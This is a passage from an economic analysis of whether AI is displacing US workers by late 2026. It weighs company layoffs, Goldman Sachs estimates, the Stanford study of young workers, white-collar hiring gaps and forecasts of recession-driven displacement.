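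Accenture said from the start of its 2025 job cuts that it would hire people with other skills. Its workforce was larger a year later, as it had predicted, so that growth shouldn't count as a reversal. It would be a reversal if Accenture were recruiting people with the same skills as those it had just let go, but the company has published too little about the people who left or the people it hired for anyone to check.

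### The five companies by route

None of the five companies is a clear case of AI-washing. The table gives the most likely route for each company and how strong the evidence is that AI contributed.

| Company | Most likely route | Evidence that AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| UPS | None of the AI routes for most cuts; lost Amazon parcels, with help from conventional automation | Very weak for drivers and handlers; possible but unproven for managers |
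| Amazon | Removal of management layers, with a partial budget shift and perhaps anticipatory cuts | Moderate for the budget shift; weak for task replacement |
| Walmart | Headcount restraint | Weak; sales per worker were already rising before the forecast |
| Goldman Sachs | Headcount restraint, with a small anticipatory cut | Strong for the bank's intention; weak for any measurable effect |
| Accenture | Skills exit | Moderate for a change in skills; weak for task replacement; lost federal contracts also fit |

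## Whether replacement has begun: the May 2026 claim and the employment data

In May 2026 some commentators claimed that "the great replacement has begun", meaning that AI was starting to replace workers throughout the economy. (The phrase is also the name of an unrelated conspiracy theory about migration.) US data up to early December support the much narrower claim that employers were hiring fewer young people for office jobs that AI can partly do. Layoffs were historically low, and AI's measurable effect on total employment was small.

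The claim came amid public concern about AI job losses, which Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs later wrote had reached "a fever pitch this spring" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). On 27 May, *The AI tech job slaughter gets real* (2026) described tech companies firing people either to replace them with AI or to pay for AI infrastructure, but expressed doubt that the technology worked well enough. A week later, Nordqvist (2026) wrote in *CEOs planning job cuts* that AI layoffs were "no longer theoretical".

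The argument rests on four premises:

- Job cuts have spread beyond the tech industry.
- AI can do the work of the people who leave.
- Once some firms replace staff with AI, others will copy them.
- New jobs will not absorb the people displaced.

Replacement could begin at a few firms without any copying, but it would cause lasting mass unemployment only if all four premises were true.

### Signs outside the tech industry

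In late October 2026, a Goldman memo described AI's effects on jobs as spreading from tech to finance, telecoms, technical services and administrative work. According to *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026), the memo's chart showed higher unemployment in industries with more AI exposure.

This was a change from December 2025, when Goldman still found no economy-wide relationship between AI exposure and employment, Fortune (2025) reported. By October 2026 the bank found significantly higher unemployment in service industries that used more AI, but the link with slower job growth was too weak to distinguish from chance, according to 赵 in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*. In December it called the links with higher unemployment and slower job growth statistically significant, Lichtenberg reported.

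Such a link can have other causes. If consulting and software firms hired too many people in 2021 and also adopted AI early, their job growth would be weak in 2026 even if AI had replaced nobody.

Call centres are a stronger case because AI tools for answering customers were already in use. In August 2026 research, Goldman put call-centre employment at 39% below trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany, according to Webull's *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm*. A purely American cause, such as federal budget cuts, would not explain all three. But call centres also lose work to cheaper countries and self-service websites, so AI may not account for the whole shortfall.

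Productivity figures support the same conclusion. Eric Basmajian, a financial researcher, calculated that productivity growth in information, professional services and finance, the three sectors that use AI most, had risen from a trend of 2.2% to 5.0% since 2022. He estimated that AI had affected only about 15% of jobs so far. The Financial Times, whose report Wilkins summarises, cautioned that the gains might come from lower headcount instead of higher output. If 100 clerks in an office process 1,000 claims a week, productivity rises 5% if they process 1,050, and by about the same amount if the office cuts five clerks and still processes 1,000.

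The cuts seem to have spread beyond tech, but mainly to other office work. Goldman's December list of affected fields consists of marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs. It is no evidence that AI is replacing UPS's parcel handlers or Walmart's shop staff.

### Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs a month

Goldman estimated in May 2026 that AI was reducing employment in the affected US industries by about 11,000 jobs a month on net, down from an April estimate of 16,000.

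For the April estimate, Goldman economist Elsie Peng combined two scores for each occupation. One measures how easily AI could take over the work. The other, from economists at the International Monetary Fund, measures how well AI could augment a worker by doing some tasks in a job that still needs human judgment, creativity or social skills. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) compares customer-service staff with interior designers. Both are exposed to AI, but designers do less structured work and have to visit sites, so AI is more likely to help them than replace them.

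Peng estimated that substitution had removed about 25,000 jobs a month over the past year while augmentation had added about 9,000, a net loss of about 16,000 a month, Fortune (2026) reported. Augmentation can add jobs because lower prices attract customers. If AI halves the hours needed to design a room, and three times as many people then pay for a design, designers have 50% more work.

According to Goldman, the loss raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage point, but the true effect was probably smaller because the model did not fully count the people hired to build data centres or the extra demand for labour when AI raises incomes.

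Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, attributes the fall in monthly AI-related job losses from 16,000 to 11,000 to data-centre construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. It is unclear whether the 11,000 figure includes those construction jobs. If it does, AI was eliminating about 20,000 other jobs a month. If it covers only the industries that AI disrupts, the net loss across the whole economy was closer to 2,000 a month.

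The smaller loss fits better with Goldman's October note. According to 赵's description of the note, job growth in the most exposed industries had been about 10,000 below its long-run trend, presumably per month, and hiring for AI-related construction had offset most of the shortfall.

Even a loss of 11,000 jobs a month, or 132,000 a year, is small for the US labour market, where employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone. Finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected a much larger loss from AI, about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or 42,000 a month.

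### Young workers in the Stanford study

The effect is much easier to see among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of economy-wide job losses.

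The Stanford University researchers used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, then compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

For every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, the study's percentages work out as follows:

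| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 570 | 507 | down 11% |
| Three less exposed groups | 430 | 473 | up 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | down 2% |

If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, they would have employed 627 young people instead of 507, a shortfall of 120, or 19% of 627. Some of those 120 people probably took jobs in the less exposed occupations, so they weren't all out of work. Total employment in the age group fell by only 20.

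The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown fairly steadily. The main results in earlier versions of the study, 13% and then 16%, came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm.

Hiring of young workers into exposed jobs fell behind hiring into less exposed ones, but the rate at which young workers in exposed jobs left their employers fell after 2022, at least as much as it did for those in less exposed jobs. The GitHub Copilot study by Raymond and Dillon also found less junior hiring without more departures.

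Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people used Anthropic's AI model Claude for tasks in each occupation. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do the task for them, and was flat or rose where they mostly worked with it. Replacement by AI should produce this pattern, while high interest rates or remote work would not obviously do so.

Still, the researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Education is the most serious complication. When they compared only the most and least exposed groups, at firms with records back to 2018, they found a gap in young people's employment growth of about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced it to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, the gap was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable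 from zero.

AI exposure and education overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that 63% of young graduates work in professional, management, business or financial occupations, compared with 17% of young people without a degree. A poor job market for graduates could therefore look like an AI effect. But if AI is best at the textbook knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so a general slump for graduates is less likely to be the whole explanation.

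Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The researchers reply that the exposed occupations were back near their earlier relative position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than a return to normal. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

It is less certain that the 19% applies to the whole country. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical US firms, and too few of them are in retail and hospitality. Surveys of the whole population show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in the summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to modelling choices after they improved their data.

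The gap persisted when they left out tech firms and computer occupations. Goldman's August study of more than 800 occupations also found the strongest effects among entry-level staff, but it too found that the effect on the wider labour market was small. City AM's *Goldman* names consulting and advertising as industries where juniors were falling behind experienced colleagues.

### The missing white-collar jobs

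The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US (covered in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

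The size of such a gap depends heavily on the trend it is measured against. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's economist Gad Levanon had earlier estimated a gap twice as large. Employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew 1.9% a year from 2015 to 2019. Levanon extended that growth to 2026 and found actual employment about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below that trend.

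Those figures imply about 34.5 million actual jobs in these industries. The table shows how the shortfall would change if their normal growth had been slower, assuming the trend runs for seven years from 2019.

| Normal growth per year | Jobs expected in 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 37.5 million | 3.0 million |
| 1.5% | 36.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 1.3% | 36.0 million | 1.5 million |
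| 1.0% | 35.2 million | 0.7 million |

A slowdown in growth of less than one percentage point a year would account for most of the missing jobs. An ageing population and lower immigration could slow growth by themselves. Levanon called the 3 million figure an approximation and thought that even a generous reduction would leave 2 million.

The timing also makes AI a poor explanation for why the decline started. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and hardly any company could have rebuilt its office work around it. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists the correction of pandemic over-hiring and the streamlining of operations as causes, along with automation. AI may still explain why white-collar hiring stayed weak in 2025 and 2026.

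### What AI can do and whether firms copy each other

Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, reports a survey in which over 90% of executives said AI had had no impact on employment, and almost as many said it had not affected productivity. That result is compatible with the Stanford study, because if AI reduces junior hiring at one company in ten, most executives will truthfully report no effect.

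The survey is much better evidence of what AI had done so far than of what it can do. Lichtenberg reported that only 25% of US workplaces used AI in any business function by December 2026. In October, when the figure was 23%, Briggs argued that even this overstated automation, because most of those workplaces had not built AI into every process where it could help. He expected most of the productivity gains to come later.

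Some evidence suggests that AI adds work. Wilkins cites the workplace-analytics company ActivTrak, which found that AI users worked 90 minutes more per day than non-users. But the busiest employees may be the most eager to try a tool they hope will save time, in which case AI didn't cause the longer hours.

The best evidence that AI can replace people therefore still covers only certain jobs, such as answering customers' calls and writing routine code. It doesn't show that AI could have done the work of everyone who left Amazon or Accenture.

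Many executives say they intend to copy other companies' AI layoffs. Nordqvist reports that the consultancy Mercer surveyed 825 senior executives and 1,650 human-resources leaders in sixteen countries, and the vast majority expected AI-driven layoffs at their own companies within two years. Those layoffs could be very small, though, and service firms in the New York Fed's surveys had expected far more AI layoffs than they later reported.

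Companies are talking more about AI and jobs. By early 2026, 24% of those in the Russell 3000, an index of US shares, mentioned AI and labour together on their earnings calls. Fortune (2025) reported that companies discussing AI in connection with their staff were cutting job openings more sharply than others. These companies may have been following each other, or may all have faced the same weak demand and new software.

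Goldman's count of AI layoffs fell from about 21,900 in April to 1,200 in October. It should have kept rising after the spring if companies had been copying each other's AI layoffs. November's rebound in the Challenger report probably came largely from Procter & Gamble and Allstate. Companies may still be copying each other's hiring restraint, which these counts don't include.

### How weak hiring and few layoffs can coexist

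Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Payrolls fell by 6,000 from October, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reduced its payroll figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. The 6,000 drop is well within the survey's margin of error, but together these figures suggest that the labour market had almost stopped growing.

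Employers had not begun to shed workers quickly. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week over the four weeks to 7 November, the lowest average on record, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). People who have never had a job generally can't claim, so the figure leaves out graduates who fail to find a first job.

US employers made 5.4 million hires in September and laid off 1.6 million people. If total employment was roughly flat, about 5.4 million people must have left their jobs that month, including 3.8 million who resigned, retired or left for other reasons. Employers could remove 11,000 jobs in a month through attrition by reducing hiring by only 0.2%.

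Weak hiring also makes people reluctant to resign. Suppose an office of 100 people normally loses and replaces ten a year. If only six leave, it needs only six recruits to stay the same size, so it hires four fewer people without cutting any jobs. Such a slowdown hurts young people most because they depend on new openings. It probably explains some of the decline in Stanford's figures, though not why young people in AI-exposed jobs did worse than others.

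The unemployment rate can stay low because it counts only people who are looking for work, which leaves out those who stay at university or give up searching. It also depends on how many people join the labour force. If 100,000 people join in a month, the economy needs 96,000 new jobs to keep unemployment at 4%, but it needs no new jobs if nobody joins.

According to Goldman Sachs, Briggs attributed the late-2025 slowdown in job growth to tariff uncertainty and a sharp fall in immigration, neither of which is related to AI. Goldman also expected unemployment to rise from 4.3% in January to 4.5% during 2026, but it fell. The low unemployment rate is good evidence against mass displacement, but it can't rule out a hiring effect as small as Goldman's estimate.

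### Where displaced workers might go

AI may so far have created more jobs than companies say it has destroyed. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and estimated in December that data-centre construction had added 319,000 jobs since 2022 beyond the normal trend for building work. Lichtenberg warned against comparing the two figures directly, partly because the construction figure is an estimate rather than a headcount.

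Many of the people whom AI displaces are also unlikely to move into construction. An insurance-claims clerk can't become an electrician in a few weeks. The American Edge Project, which Lichtenberg cites, expects the data-centre boom to produce about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent ones in operations.

*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people who lose their jobs to technology take about five weeks longer to find a new one, and that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest. Older workers therefore seem to suffer most when laid off, while the young suffer most from reduced hiring.

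Briggs nevertheless thinks the economy could absorb a much larger loss. In June he estimated that AI would displace about 15 million US workers over ten years, or 1.5 million a year. The economy already creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, the Miami Herald reported, so a 5% increase in job creation would make up for the losses. Briggs expected unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year if the displacement was gradual.

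That calculation shows that new jobs could absorb displaced workers, but not that the jobs would suit them or be near where they live. UBS, a Swiss bank, also expected "significant occupational churn and periodic dislocation" rather than a lasting rise in unemployment. The premise that new jobs will not absorb displaced workers is the weakest of the four so far, partly because so few people have been displaced.

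### Briggs's case that layoffs will come in a recession

In October 2026 Briggs forecast that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. He expected much of the disruption to come when the economy weakened. If he is right, layoffs could stay low while the economy is healthy and still rise in a downturn.

The 9% figure is based on the effects of past technology. According to 赵, Goldman found that each 1% rise in productivity from new technology raised the rate at which workers lost or left jobs by a cumulative 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points and lowered the hiring rate by about 0.2 points. Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. Multiplying by 15 gives displacement of 7.5% to 9% and a hiring effect of 3%.

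That is a long extrapolation, and the multiplication gives the same answer however quickly the gain arrives. A 15% gain over twenty years would give people time to retire or retrain, but the same gain over five years might overwhelm them. Briggs's estimate has also changed. In August 2025, he and Sarah Dong put displacement at 6% to 7%, with a range of 3% to 14%, using the same productivity assumption.

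His evidence on timing shows that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady in good times but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. It also shows that, across industries, a 1% productivity gain raised unemployment by a peak of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and by another 0.1 to 0.2 points when overall unemployment was already rising.

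Briggs also studied 25 occupations that technology had disrupted especially badly, including proofreaders, file clerks, bank tellers, mail sorters and insurance underwriters. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25% over five years, and by about another 4% for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. An occupation with 100,000 workers would typically have 75,000 left after five years, or roughly 63,000 if unemployment also rose by three points.

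These occupations are close to a worst case, because Goldman chose the ones where technology had hurt employment most. Photo processors lost nearly 60% of their jobs because digital cameras removed the need for their product, whereas people still need an accountant's reports when software drafts them.

A recession could trigger cuts because managers are under pressure to save money and can blame the economy. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman economists David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei made a similar argument in October 2025. They added that the effect is strongest when a recession follows a productivity boom in which firms may have hired too many people. But recessions hit factories hard anyway, so some of the routine jobs may have been lost to collapsing demand or to production moving abroad rather than to automation.

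AI's effects so far also differ from this history. In 19 of the 25 occupations, the rate at which people left or lost their jobs rose, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. By contrast, Stanford found fewer departures and less hiring among young workers after 2022. Either AI is at an earlier stage than the technologies in Goldman's sample were, or companies are using it to shrink their workforces more gently.

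The forecast would also require displacement to accelerate to 1.5 million people a year for ten years, over eleven times Goldman's estimate of 11,000 a month. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs during two recession years, that would be 3.75 million a year, and job creation would have to rise by 12.5% to absorb them while employers were cutting back.

Sceptics think AI may never replace workers on a large scale. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, compares work to a sandwich. AI shrinks the filling, but the bun grows because people spend more time checking and supervising. He and his colleague Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect it to change work without suddenly eliminating it.

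Richard Hanania, a political writer, says there has been no visible progress towards the most dramatic forecasts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later unemployment was 4.0%. The economy has not moved towards Amodei's prediction, though the period it covers runs until 2030.

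Hanania also argues that managers keep people for reasons unrelated to their output, such as having someone to boss around, sharing the blame when things go wrong, or avoiding guilt over layoffs. This plausibly explains why companies don't cut every job they could. It is less reassuring about a recession, when a manager who is losing money can no longer afford loyal subordinates with little to do, and in that respect it fits Goldman's forecast fairly well.

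Goldman expects the US economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027, without a recession. It thinks hiring and layoffs will stay low for about another year, and that AI displacement will have a larger effect after that. Few layoffs in 2027 would therefore be consistent with both Goldman's view and the sceptics'. The next downturn would be a better test. If Briggs is right, AI-exposed occupations will then lose more jobs than others that are equally sensitive to recessions, and those jobs will not return in the recovery.
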